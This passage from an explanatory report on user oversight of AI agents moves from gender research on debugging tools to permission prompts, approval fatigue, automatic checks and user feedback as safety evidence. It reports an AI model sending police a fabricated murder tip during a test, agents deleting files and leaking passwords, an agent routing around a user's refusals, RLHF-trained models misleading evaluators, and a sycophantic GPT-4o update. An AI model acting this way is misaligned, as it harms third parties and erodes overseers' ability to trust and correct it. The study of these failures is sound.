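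Among women, self-efficacy accounted for about 18% of the variation in how effectively they used the features. Among men it accounted for under 2%, and the researchers concluded that confidence matters for women's use of such tools but not for men's. The data don't support so strong a conclusion. A link can be significant in one small group and not in another even if it is equally strong in both. If both correlations were positive, a standard comparison of the two gives p of about 0.28, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Salon's *Softer software for women* (2007) overstated the finding further, saying that among the women, only the confident ones had used the debugging feature at all.

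Another objection is that students working in a research program may not behave like people at work. Beckwith, Inman and colleagues (2007) tested this in *On to the Real World* by studying real-world users with a real spreadsheet in Excel, and concluded that the laboratory findings were "quite robust". Confidence again predicted success for women but not for men, and women with low confidence relied on familiar features. The repeated result is harder to attribute to chance, though the second study came from the same research group.

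### When tinkering helps

In the 2005 data, some people put an X on a cell and immediately removed it, with no obvious purpose. They were consistently men. Teachers often encourage such playful experimenting because it helps people learn, so Beckwith, Kissinger and colleagues (2006) tested whether it also helps people debug in *Tinkering and Gender in End-User Programmers' Debugging*.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to two versions of the spreadsheet program. In the simple version, one click placed or removed a mark, and explanations were short. The high-support version had longer explanations and the "Help Me Test" button. It also let people mark a value as "seems right maybe" or "seems wrong maybe", to reassure those who didn't feel sure enough to judge. This version took more clicking and reading. Each person had 57 minutes to work on two spreadsheets, which contained ten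 planted errors in total. They counted it as tinkering when someone turned a feature on and their next action was to turn it off.

| | Participants | Average acts of tinkering | Average errors fixed (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, simple version | 20 | 27.3 | 5.9 |
| Women, simple version | 17 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| Men, high-support version | 16 | 10.1 | 6.5 |
| Women, high-support version | 23 | 11.7 | 5.3 |

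The men with the simple version tinkered about twice as much as anyone else, but the extra tinkering did not help them. None of the differences in errors fixed was statistically significant. The men who tinkered most between edits fixed fewer errors. Women who tinkered more often tested more of the spreadsheet, and people who tested more fixed more errors.

Part of the explanation may be that some men repeated actions from which they could learn nothing new. One man switched the same feature on and off several times in the same cell and fixed none of the ten errors. Such repeats made up nearly 17% of the tinkering by men with the simple version, almost twice the share in any other group. The men who repeated actions most had the poorest understanding of the X-marks.

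Among both men and women, those who paused more often after an action, for at least three seconds, fixed more errors and understood the tool better. Women paused more often than men (220 times on average, compared with 190). Beckwith and colleagues think the pauses gave people time to reflect. That is plausible, but the count may partly measure how busy people were, because someone who does more in an hour will also pause more often. Longer pauses also went with fewer errors fixed. There may be a similar link in the coding-agent study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where participants spent 62% of the task not typing when they resolved a silent defect, compared with 43% when they missed it.

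Women who used the high-support version ended the session significantly less confident than they had begun, and the drop was larger for those who tinkered more at a stretch. The other groups' confidence hardly changed. The researchers had built this version partly for people with low confidence, but the extra features may have made the program look harder to master. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by adding another panel every time users complain about transparency.

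### How women and men search for errors

Even people who are willing to use a tool may find that it doesn't support the way they work. In *Testing vs. code inspection vs. what else?*, Subrahmaniyan, Beckwith and colleagues (2008) asked people to debug spreadsheets and describe their strategies. They found that men and women debug "in quite different ways" and that existing tools may be especially poor at supporting women's strategies.

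*End-User Debugging Strategies* (Grigoreanu, Burnett and colleagues, 2012) reports as the main gender difference that women's success was associated with *code inspection*, reading formulas widely and in detail to understand the whole spreadsheet, while men's was associated with *dataflow*, following one formula's links from cell to cell. A project report on Grantome adds that many popular programs help people follow links, but reading the formulas is often cumbersome.

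This fits the *selectivity hypothesis*, an older idea from psychology that men tend to follow the most noticeable clue, while women tend to gather fuller information before deciding. Neither habit is better in general. Grigoreanu and colleagues describe a study of auditors in which women were more efficient at a complex task and men at a simple one.

Women's thoroughness has also appeared in studies of software that learns. *GenderMag* (Burnett, Stumpf and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people helped a program sort email by pointing out keywords. Women looked at the same number of messages as men but supplied significantly more keywords and spent longer doing it. In the 2011 study of the email sorter with a bar for each word, women had more trouble than men deciding which word to change and how to proceed. That study had only 11 pairs of students, so the result is weak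 evidence, but it suggests how a thorough user might struggle when a program offers her thousands of words to choose from.

An agent's trace mainly suits people who like to follow links. The shop owner could start at "declined" and work back through the steps to the order date. If she would rather understand the whole arrangement first, she needs something a trace doesn't provide, such as one page listing her instructions and the agent's assumptions and permissions.

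### Redesigning the tools

The Oregon State group also tried to change the tools. *Explaining Debugging Strategies to End-User Programmers* (Subrahmaniyan, Kissinger and colleagues, 2007) describes a prototype that used short videos and text to explain how to debug, since earlier help had covered only what each feature did. *Can Feature Design Reduce the Gender Gap in End-User Software Development Environments?* (Grigoreanu, Cao and colleagues, 2008) then compared the original spreadsheet program with a version that added two features meant for people with low self-efficacy. The study measured confidence, attitudes, use of the testing and debugging features, and performance.

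Burnett and colleagues later wrote that this line of work had narrowed gender gaps while improving everyone's attitudes and use of the features. *Gender pluralism in problem-solving software*, which also went from finding differences to redesigning the program, reports improvements for both sexes and smaller differences between them on some measures, including confidence. A smaller confidence gap is worth having, but it doesn't by itself mean that people catch more errors.

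A later tool, StratCel, produced much larger gains in debugging. *A Strategy-Centric Approach to the Design of End-User Debugging Tools*, by Grigoreanu, Burnett and Robertson, presents it as an Excel add-in that turns a spreadsheet into a to-do list. Each item is a formula, or a block of cells with matching formulas, shown next to a description of what the formula should do. The user marks each item as checked or as one to revisit. People who like to read everything can go down the list in order, and those who prefer to follow clues can jump around and still see what they have skipped.

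Five people, recruited from a knitting circle and an archery club, had 45 minutes to debug a real gradebook with StratCel. The researchers compared them with eight people who had done the same task in plain Excel for an earlier study. The typical StratCel user found 9 of the 12 errors and fixed 8, while the typical plain Excel user found 4.5 and fixed 2. (The figures for fixes don't quite agree, because the medians given for women and men in plain Excel, 3.5 and 2.5, are too high for an overall figure of 2.) Both novices in the StratCel group found at least as many errors as the experts who used plain Excel.

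StratCel did a good part of the searching. Six of the errors were formulas that didn't match their neighbors, which StratCel put on the to-do list from the start, and all five users fixed all six. But the users also found two errors that the researchers hadn't known about, in parts of the gradebook nobody had checked. A list that includes every formula seems to help users find such errors.

StratCel is weaker evidence about gender because women and men did almost equally well without it. In plain Excel, the median woman found 4.5 errors and the median man 5. With StratCel, both medians were 9. One experienced user warned that the design makes it easy to check an item off without really having looked at it.

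### Five styles and four personas

In 2012 a product manager at a company that makes software for adjusting hearing aids wrote to Burnett and colleagues for help. The software had to work for women as well as men, but he had found no method in the research for checking whether it did. The researchers developed GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, so that software teams could check their own products without a background in gender research.

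The method uses five problem-solving styles in which research had repeatedly found average differences between women and men. It assigns these styles to *personas*, invented users whom the team imagines working with the software. The personas are Abby (Abi in later versions), Tim, and two Pats, Patricia and Patrick, who differ only in gender.

| Style | Abby | Patricia and Patrick | Tim |
|---|---|---|---|
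| Reason for using technology | What it lets her accomplish | What it lets them accomplish | Finds it fun |
| Handling information | Gathers fairly complete information first | Gather fairly complete information first | Follows the first promising lead |
| Confidence with computers | Low | Medium | High |
| Attitude to risk | Avoids it | Avoid it | Tolerates it |
| Tinkering | Avoids it | Tinker and reflect | Enjoys it, sometimes too much |

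The team chooses a task and writes down the ideal series of steps for completing it. It then goes through the software one step at a time, which designers call a *cognitive walkthrough*. For each smaller goal, the team asks whether the persona would think of it. For each action, the team asks whether she would notice that the action is available, connect it with the effect she wants, and see afterward that she had made progress. GenderMag adds the persona's name to these questions, requires the team to explain its answers, and includes a reminder of her five styles at every step.

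### A walkthrough of one agent screen

Suppose the refund agent shows its plan each morning and asks the shop owner to check it. The screen lists four steps: read new returns, apply the 30-day rule, send refunds, email customers. Below them are two buttons, "Approve" and "Edit plan". A small gray arrow beside each step opens its details, and those for the second step include "30 days from order date". The designers expect her to open the details, spot the mistake, edit the plan and approve it.

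The team starts with Abby. She would probably think of checking how the agent applies the rule, since she likes full information before she acts. But the four steps look complete, and nothing on the screen shows that there is more to read. She may not notice the arrow either, because it has no label and she doesn't click on things just to see what they do.

If she does find the wrong date, she has to realize that "Edit plan" lets her correct it. She avoids risks, so she may not click the button if she thinks it could cancel the morning's refunds or start everything again. If she makes the change, the screen returns to the same four short steps and she can't tell whether it worked. Because her confidence is low, she may assume that she did something wrong.

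Tim would happily click the arrow, but he follows the first promising lead, such as a sensible list of steps with an "Approve" button. He might also change a setting out of curiosity and forget to change it back.

The team could print "30 days from order date" on the main screen, label the arrow "See how this rule works", and add a line under "Edit plan" saying that no money moves until she approves. After an edit, the screen could highlight what changed. None of these changes would get in Tim's way, and the first would help him most, since he might never open the details.

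A walkthrough like this can only predict trouble. It may show that Abby would never reach the words "order date", but not whether a real shop owner who read them would realize they were wrong.

### What teams found with the method

At the hearing-aid company, five employees tried an early version of the method, and four more joined them later. They found three problems in a simple task meant as a warm-up, six in a second task and 12 in a third. Many were ordinary design faults, such as controls in odd places or no sign that an action had worked. Often the designers had assumed that users would work things out by tinkering. The team kept forgetting about the five problem-solving styles, so the method now repeats them at every step.

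Burnett and colleagues then asked ten professional designers to evaluate a game that teaches programming. Five used GenderMag with Abby, and five used an ordinary walkthrough with Tim. The GenderMag group mentioned the styles almost twice as often. The groups differed in both method and persona, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Both trials show that professionals can use the method and that it makes them think about users unlike themselves. They provide less evidence about whether the software improves as a result. Vorvoreanu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Gender Biases to Gender-Inclusive Design* that general methods in this field mostly detect gender biases and don't fix them. Tests of redesigned software are more convincing. Researchers who redesigned parts of GitHub, a website where programmers share code, found that the changes made it easier to use for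 people whose problem-solving styles the original had neglected.

### Gender or style

The evidence for these average differences extends beyond small groups of students. Burnett and colleagues describe an analysis of five studies at a large software company, with almost 3,000 participants in all, including professional programmers. Women and men differed significantly in which features they chose, how much they tinkered and explored, and how confident they were.

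Men's and women's problem-solving styles overlap, though. In the company's data on confidence, men were concentrated at the high end, while women were spread fairly evenly over high, medium and low. If a third of women fall into each group, a designer who assumes that a woman has low confidence will be wrong two times out of three.

This makes stereotyping a real risk. Salon's columnist admitted that she bristled at the idea of a "gentler presentation" of a debugging tool for women. A persona could do more damage, because a whole team spends hours imagining her. One designer in the laboratory study justified a prediction about Abby by saying "she's not someone who would try". If using the method led him to believe this of women in general, he would have learned something false.

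Burnett and colleagues reply that leaving gender out wouldn't help, since most people picture a man when they hear the supposedly neutral word "user". They gave all four personas the same job, the same mathematical ability and equal skill with the technology they use regularly. They included the two Pats to show that a woman and a man can have identical styles, and that "the gender label itself is not the point". These precautions are sensible, but the laboratory study used only Abby and Tim, the two extremes, so it didn't test whether the Pats prevent stereotyping.

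If style is what matters, it should predict people's behavior better than gender does. The 2006 tinkering experiment offers some support for this. Across all 76 participants, self-efficacy accounted for 9% of the variation in how much of the spreadsheet people tested and 13% of the variation in how well they understood the X-marks, while average scores on these measures didn't differ significantly between women and men. The effects are modest, and in the 2005 and Excel studies confidence seemed to matter only for women, so gender may still matter. A better test would measure all five styles and gender in the same large group and compare how well each predicts who finds an error.

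The answer may not change much about how to design an agent. The software usually has no information about its user's gender or problem-solving style, and guessing either would be a mistake. It can show the rule on screen for people who don't explore and keep the full trace available for people who do.

### Women and men supervising an agent

In their coding-agent experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between participants' gender and whether they caught silent defects. The experiment had 23 men, 12 women and one non-binary participant.

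The sample is too small to rule out anything but a very large difference between men and women. Each person faced two silent defects, and most resolved one or none. Even if men and women had resolved the same share, the margin of error on the difference would be about 25 percentage points either way. The data could therefore be consistent with men resolving half of such defects and women a quarter, or the reverse.

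The result doesn't contradict the spreadsheet experiments either. Women and men also fixed about the same number of errors in those, but differed in confidence and in how readily they took up an unfamiliar tool. Dissanayake and colleagues taught everyone the interface in two practice tasks, and don't report whether women and men differed in how readily they used the optional panel for running their own tests. Their participants also volunteered for a programming study, which people with very little confidence in their computer skills are unlikely to do.

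## Approving an agent's actions while it works

By the time the shop owner reads her evening summary, the agent has sent the refunds and emails. To prevent a mistake, she has to check the agent's work during the run, which many agents let her do. How well this works bears on the last dispute between the three views, which is whether users' checks make agents safe.

### What the user needs to know at each check

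In a *plan review*, the agent shows what it intends to do before it starts. A *permission prompt* pauses a single action until the user allows or refuses it. Users can also *interrupt* the agent, or *take over* and do a step themselves. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a prompt when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the agent's usual scope.

Each check depends on knowledge that she may not have at the time. If the plan includes the step "apply the 30-day rule", she has to realize that the rule can be read two ways before a return comes up that the two readings would treat differently. To judge a prompt that reads "Email customer: declined, 35 days", she needs the delivery date. To interrupt in time, she has to be watching when the agent goes wrong. In the first study for *When Should Users Check?*, six of the eight people said they were still unsure when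 to look, even though they could take control. If she takes over, she also has to know what the agent has already done, or she may pay the same refund twice.

Mitchell and colleagues add that a good approver has to judge each action as an expert on the task would, while keeping the plan and the agent's earlier actions in mind. Commercial products give users little help with this. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that the products often leave users to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they can barely inspect or control. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

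### Reports of damaged files

Some of the best-documented failures involve agents that work directly on people's computers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents mishandling files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 158 of them, someone had suffered harm. The rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Agents had replaced source files with placeholders, leaked passwords and wiped entire drives. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

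Zhong and colleagues list the user's review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, including a few of the same reports, the prompt hadn't shown what the action would do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. The user's review was a less common cause than the model, which contributed to 168 reports, or the software around the model, which contributed to 218.

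Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such reports, because people don't post about sessions in which nothing went wrong or an approval prompt stopped a deletion. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the 290 reports. That would suggest a serious danger if only 5% of all sessions ran on automatic approval, but no added danger if 28% did.

### How people answer prompts

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Most said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something (77%) or when a request is unexpected (64%). But a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10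 seconds I have to click something".

Users also can't always tell what effect a refusal has had. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want agents to let users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The shop owner could then tell her agent not to send a rejection email at all, so that it wouldn't try again with politer wording.

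People appear to review an agent's actions less carefully than they say they do. Anthropic makes the programming agent Claude Code. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

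Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and, during each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own computers, but ordinary users would probably find such a command harder to recognize than professionals would.

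Experience seems to change how people supervise an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted more. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, full automatic approval rose from 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may have learned to save their attention for signs of trouble, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments or how many problems they missed.

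### What hundreds of prompts cost

Zhong and colleagues write that users who turn prompts off do so because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In an experiment with people from outside the software industry, those who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each decision (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*).

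At that pace, 200 prompts take 27 minutes. Suppose one prompt in 500 concerns a harmful action. The user will see one every two or three sessions, after more than an hour of answering prompts. If she refuses 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, she will spend about eight hours answering 3,700 prompts for each one she stops. That time is well spent if the action would have wiped out her order records, but not if it would have cost her as much as a coat. Since careful reading would change her answer to only one prompt in 500, she will be tempted to skim.

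### Fewer prompts in plainer words

Supporters of better tools can reply that these prompts are badly designed. An agent could ask for approval only before actions that are hard to undo, and say what will happen in terms the user understands, such as "Pay this customer $120. You can't reverse this." Salerno and colleagues recommend showing in the prompt whether the user can undo the action.

Yan tested part of this idea by having 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, mostly to do with email and a trip. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

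The first group was asked to approve every action. For the second group, a model let through eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that nobody had requested. People in the third group first set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How permissions worked | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
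|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions to the user | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

Even with plain descriptions and only 18 prompts, people in the first group approved 40% of the unrequested actions. Some of those approvals weren't really mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would appreciate. Excluding that action, the approval rate was 32%. But 12 of the 34 people also let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

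Removing the harmless prompts didn't make people stricter about the others. The group that set its own rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A rule of "never" for private information would have blocked two of those actions without hindering the task, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to whether a permission system protects them.

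The experiment lasted about 11 minutes and nobody's money was at stake, so it provides little evidence about fatigue. It can't show whether plain wording helped, because no group saw technical wording, but it does show that plain wording isn't enough. It also didn't test dishonest prompts. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that only 8.6% of 303 people perceived that a compromised agent was deceiving them.

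Better timing of checks has shown clearer benefits. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 30-step task. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo 28 steps, but if she checks at step 10, it has to redo eight. *When Should Users Check?* presents a model that places a few checks where they should save the most time, taking into account the time needed to check, find the error, correct it and redo the work. In a test with 48 people, participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with these checks than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred them. But a check at step 10 makes the agent safer only if the user recognizes the mistake and the agent hasn't already done something irreversible at step 4.

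### Letting users change the plan

Reviewing a plan requires one decision instead of hundreds, and people seem to take that decision more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of permission requests. But they may have changed their minds about what they wanted, and a higher rejection rate isn't evidence that they reject the right plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether taking part in an agent's work makes people better judges of it. The 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither.

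Taking part in planning didn't make people better at judging whether to trust the plan. Every group was right about half the time. Three of the agent's six plans were flawed, and at most 27% of any group judged one of those correctly, mainly because people trusted plans that looked plausible.

Letting people edit the agent's plan had mixed effects on the results. In one task, the agent had combined two currency trades into a single step, so it carried out only one. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people's edits made all three good plans worse on average. In an alarm-setting task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to about 78%.

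Checking each step helped most with a trip to Japan, where the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from about 5% to about 22%, but most people still let the wrong itinerary through. Taking part in the agent's work also made the task more demanding.

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a very old model, and a rigid plan format that participants had to learn first. Newer agents write better plans, but that doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for involving users. As more plans start out correct, a user's edit is less likely to fix an error and more likely to introduce one.

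### Automatic checks and undo

In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands that testers had judged. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943, a very small gain for so many prompts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and obviously dangerous commands are well suited to an automatic check. Still, the gap between the two checks is so large that a prompt before every action is hard to defend as a safeguard for this kind of work. In October 2026, the company announced that it would make automatic checks the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, so the change will also reach people who don't write code.

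These results support the view that oversight is only nominal when prompts are routine. But the check screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it would probably let through a polite email refusing a refund.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting agents act more freely and making their actions easier to reverse. Their system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's file changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in eight of them the agents noticed the damage and undid it themselves. In the other three, the damage looked to the agent like part of the task. The user could still reject those changes if she noticed them. Undoing an action can't make a leaked password secret again, so YoloFS asks for the user's permission before an agent opens sensitive files that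 no rule covers yet.

The raincoat shop's agent could similarly prepare refunds and emails during the day and hold them until evening, when the owner would see nine decisions on one screen, each with its delivery date. People also miss errors when they review finished work, but she could correct any she noticed before the refunds and emails went out. Her customers would wait a few hours longer for an answer.

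## Users as safety evaluators

When the shop owner accepts nine of the agent's refund decisions, she shows that they looked right to her. If the agent's developer counts her approvals as evidence that the agent is safe, she becomes a *safety evaluator*, someone whose judgment serves as evidence that a system is safe for its user and for others. But she only judged whether the agent had done what she wanted, and an agent can do that and still harm someone.

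### What an approval shows

Four invented results from the shop show how the two questions come apart.

| | No harm to anyone | Harm to someone |
|---|---|---|
| The owner gets what she wanted | The agent refunds a coat that came back in time | The agent posts the fake customer reviews she asked for |
| The owner doesn't get what she wanted | The agent files a supplier's email in the wrong folder | The agent refuses a customer a refund that is due |

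If she judges correctly, her approval shows whether a result belongs in the top or bottom row, but its safety depends on the column. Approval and safety often go together because people seldom want results that hurt them. A complaint is therefore a good reason to look for a safety problem, though praise is much weaker evidence that there isn't one.

Some users want the harmful result. A person who asks for help with a scam would give the best rating to the most harmful answer, so developers can't learn from that person's ratings whether the system is safe. Other users would object if they knew about the harm, but it happens to someone else. For example, a business owner whose agent mistakenly refuses a customer's request by email never sees the customer open it, and the mistake saves her money.

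Harm can also appear long after the user approves an action. Suppose the agent puts the shop's customer list online behind a link that anyone can open. The owner approves because she wants her accountant to have access. Six months later a stranger finds the link, and by then nobody connects the leak with her approval.

Users sometimes approve of an AI's behavior even when they are the ones it harms. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study of real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, in which people gave favorable ratings to conversations where their beliefs, values or actions moved further from reality.

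### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out. One page was on a police website that collects tips from the public.

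Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

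The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the police center that vets tips. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident on September 28, 72 days after it happened, and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) states that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact, but said this didn't make a fabricated tip any less serious.

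No end user was directing the model, so the case can't show how well users notice such failures, but it does show how few people are in a position to notice them, since only Anthropic had the record of the run. The model found a form and filled it in, so someone checking only whether it had finished its task would have concluded that it had. A detective reading the tip couldn't have told that a machine wrote it. The spam filter handled the tip correctly, but nobody learned from it that an AI had gone wrong, and Fortune reports that the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them.

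In their instructions, people at an AI company listed the kinds of action they wanted to prevent but left one out, much as the shop owner did not say when her 30 days started.

### Training on approval

Users' judgments can become less reliable as evidence when a developer trains a model on them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which many developers use, people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that the program scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they sound convincing, the model can raise its score by sounding convincing.

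In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. In one type of task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. 35 hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program on their own test cases.

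The researchers compared each model before and after training. For the reading questions, they tried two scoring programs, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and pick the better one. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train on, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests people wrote themselves.

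| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Predicted judgments of such arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading questions | Predicted preferences of website visitors | 47% | 70% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After the model was trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, though the answers were barely more accurate. Lack of effort doesn't explain the increase, since evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

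Evaluators' tests were less useful for checking the trained model's programs. A wrong program from the original model typically failed an evaluator's first test, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests even more. On the reading questions, the original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which was easy to spot. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more persuasive.

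When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, the trained models misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval signal caused the misleading behavior, rather than this kind of training in general.

These models were small and are now very old, and the evaluators had a short time limit, so the percentages don't apply to today's agents. But Wen and colleagues showed, with real people, one step in the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about.

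### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release. At the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

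OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a sycophantic model update. Among other changes, it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings had probably made the problem worse because they can favor agreeable answers. It is hard to tell how much the ratings alone contributed.

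OpenAI also considered users' judgments when deciding whether to release the update. The company's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI relied on the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

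Asking more users wouldn't have helped, because a larger vote cancels out random mistakes but makes a shared preference more likely to decide the result. Suppose 55% of people prefer the more flattering of two versions. The flattering version gets a majority about 82% of the time in a vote among 100 people, and practically always among 10,000.

User feedback helped once the update was out. OpenAI spent two days watching early use and internal signals, including feedback from users, and by that Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The rating after each answer records only a user's first reaction, and she may like a flattering answer but still object to a model that flatters her all week.

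OpenAI has since committed to treating problems of this kind as reasons to stop a release, even when user tests look good, and to adding tests for sycophancy. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and comment on them directly.

Later research suggests that the preference wasn't limited to one model. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which sycophantic models validated users more often than other people did when judging the same situations, and users preferred and trusted those models more than less sycophantic ones. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers can use approvals in training only if they check those approvals against an independent measure of how carefully people are reviewing.

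### One user and ten thousand

Nearly all users encounter flattery from agents, but many dangerous failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails in a certain way once in 1,000 runs. A user who runs it 200 times has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, chance of encountering the failure at least once. If she catches 39% of the failures she encounters, the rate at which Python users resolved silent defects, her chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.39)²⁰⁰, or about 7.5%.

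She can therefore conclude little from her clean record. Even if she caught every failure, 200 runs without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. If she catches 39% of failures, the limit rises to about 3.8%, or one run in 26, so she can't distinguish an agent that fails once in 1,000 runs from one that fails 30 times as often.

Ten thousand such users make 2 million runs in total. They encounter about 2,000 failures and catch about 780, so as a group they would almost certainly notice the problem.

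The figure of 780 depends heavily on two assumptions: that every user who catches a failure reports it, and that the catch rate stays at 39%.

| Share of failures caught | Share of catches reported | Reports reaching the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | All | 780 |
| 39% | One in 20 | 39 |
| 5% | All | 100 |
| 5% | One in 20 | 5 |
| None | None | 0 |

Ordinary users probably catch fewer than 39% of failures, especially once approval fatigue sets in. But even five reports might be enough to start an investigation if somebody recognizes that they describe the same problem.

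The chances of 18% and 7.5% hold only if failures are independent and spread evenly over runs. If the failure happens only when a courier is slow, a few shops will see it every week and most will never see it. The average of 780 catches would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how the failures are spread. But if the evening summary leaves out the delivery date, it does so for all 10,000 owners, and the last row of the table applies.

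The developer also has to separate real failures from false alarms. If users wrongly complain about just one good run in 1,000, they produce about 2,000 false alarms alongside the 780 real catches, so only 28% of complaints point to an actual failure. Failures are still far easier to find among these complaints than among 2 million unsorted runs.

Fixing the failures that users report can reduce complaints more than it reduces failures, because the remaining failures are harder to catch. Suppose half of the 2,000 failures are as easy to catch as the refund defect in the coding experiment (nine people in 12) and half as hard as the timetable defect (one in 12). Users would catch about 833. If the developer then fixed all the easy ones, users would catch about 83. Complaints would fall by 90% but failures by only half, so a company that judged its agent by the number of complaints would think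 it much safer than it was.

### When one failure is too many

At a catch rate of 39%, an average of 1.6 failures go unnoticed before someone catches one, and by then that failure has happened too. That may be acceptable when the failure is a late refund, but not when an agent wipes a hospital's records.

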